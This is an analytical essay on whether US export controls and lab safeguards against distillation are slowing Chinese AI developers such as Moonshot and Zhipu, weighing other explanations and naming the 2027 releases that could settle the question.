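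Chinese engineering is the hardest cause to isolate, because good engineers also make better use of distilled data. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that when the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3, some researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and to the model's technical innovations. Chinese developers have done this work with little hardware. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10% of the world's new AI computing since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. This shortage began long before November 2026, so it could explain some of the delay that insiders now attribute to newer restrictions.

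Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is a rough comparison. Raschka puts it 177 days behind the frontier, almost three months further back than Kimi. Amazon can buy all the American chips it wants, so Moonshot must have some other advantage. That could be unauthorised distillation, but it could equally be better engineers or a decision to put its best effort into its open model. Amazon also sells other developers' models, including Claude, so it may not need Ergo to be the strongest.

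Gaps measured in months are hard to interpret because the pace of American progress changes. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on Epoch AI's index than the earlier trend would have predicted. When American models improve faster, a rival that stays three months behind falls further behind in ability, so Chinese developers could be losing ground even while the gap in months stays the same. If American developers slowed down, the gap would shrink even if the safeguards were working well.

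Restrictions might also raise Chinese developers' costs without slowing them down. The Business Times describes low cost as one of their key advantages, and a company that has to switch teacher models or move its training to Europe presumably spends more. No published measure of the gap would show that increase.

None of the reported delays is attributed to the June order, which lasted only 18 days and left distillers free to query other models. Kimi K3 came out 16 days after the controls ended. Even if Moonshot had been distilling Fable every day, the interruption would be unlikely to have delayed it by much more than 18 days. The sources attribute Zhipu's delay to safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic chose to adopt and could have adopted without any export control.

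The releases of early 2027 should provide better evidence. If nobody publishes a stronger open-weight model before the end of March, Raschka's gap will reach 211 days, well above anything he measured for a Chinese model at its release. Comparing companies would help identify the cause. ByteDance reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rival models in 2023, so safeguards should hardly affect it. If ByteDance keeps pace while Zhipu and Moonshot fall behind, safeguards are a likely reason. If Moonshot falls behind but Zhipu recovers with its own Chinese chips, the November rule is a better explanation.
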